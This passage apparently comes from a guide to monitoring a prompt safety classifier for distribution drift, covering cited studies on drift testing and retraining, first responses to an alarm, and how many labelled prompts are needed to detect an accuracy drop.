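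Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the detected change in stored, labelled data and measure the classifier's performance on the result. They first separate changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, a step that generally improved their estimates in experiments with simulated faults. For the safety classifier, this could mean reweighting labelled prompts to match a new mixture of topics, or truncating them to imitate a pipeline bug. The method can't reproduce a kind of jailbreak that is missing from the labelled data.

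Where most drift is harmful, an alarm can be useful even if it doesn't show which inputs changed or whether the model got worse. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* describes 80 experiments in which an MMD alarm triggered retraining. This gave accuracy comparable to retraining at fixed intervals and required training fewer models. A detector based on outlier counts generally did better than MMD. The experiments compared whole retraining schedules, so they don't measure how many alarms coincided with lost accuracy.

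### Responding to an alarm

A good first step is to read 20 or 30 prompts from the top of the witness ranking, which is often enough to recognise a new language, a bot, a popular jailbreak or a bug that cuts prompts short. The operator can also check whether the classifier's version has changed. Deliberate evasion needs separate defences, since Rabanser and colleagues do not present such tests as protection against a worst-case attacker.

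The next step is to label a small random sample of the traffic since the change. If accuracy was 95% before, the model will make ten or more errors on 100 labeled inputs only 3% of the time if its accuracy is unchanged, and almost always if it has dropped to 80%. Detecting a drop to 92% with 80% power takes about 380 labels.

Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of prompts are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, too few to estimate how many the classifier misses. The operator should therefore also label some of the top-ranked prompts, especially those the classifier passed as safe. Rabanser and colleagues used a similar check, measuring accuracy on the images that looked most typical of the new data, and found that it needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The top-ranked prompts represent the new kind of traffic, so their error rate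 shouldn't be used as the rate for the whole window.

If the labels show that the classifier handles the new prompts well, the operator can refresh the reference sample with them. If it fails on them, the operator can send that kind of prompt to human reviewers until a retrained version is ready. If a bug caused the change, fixing it is better than retraining on damaged inputs. A small random sample is also worth labelling every week, even without an alarm, because a change like the lock-picking policy will never trigger one.
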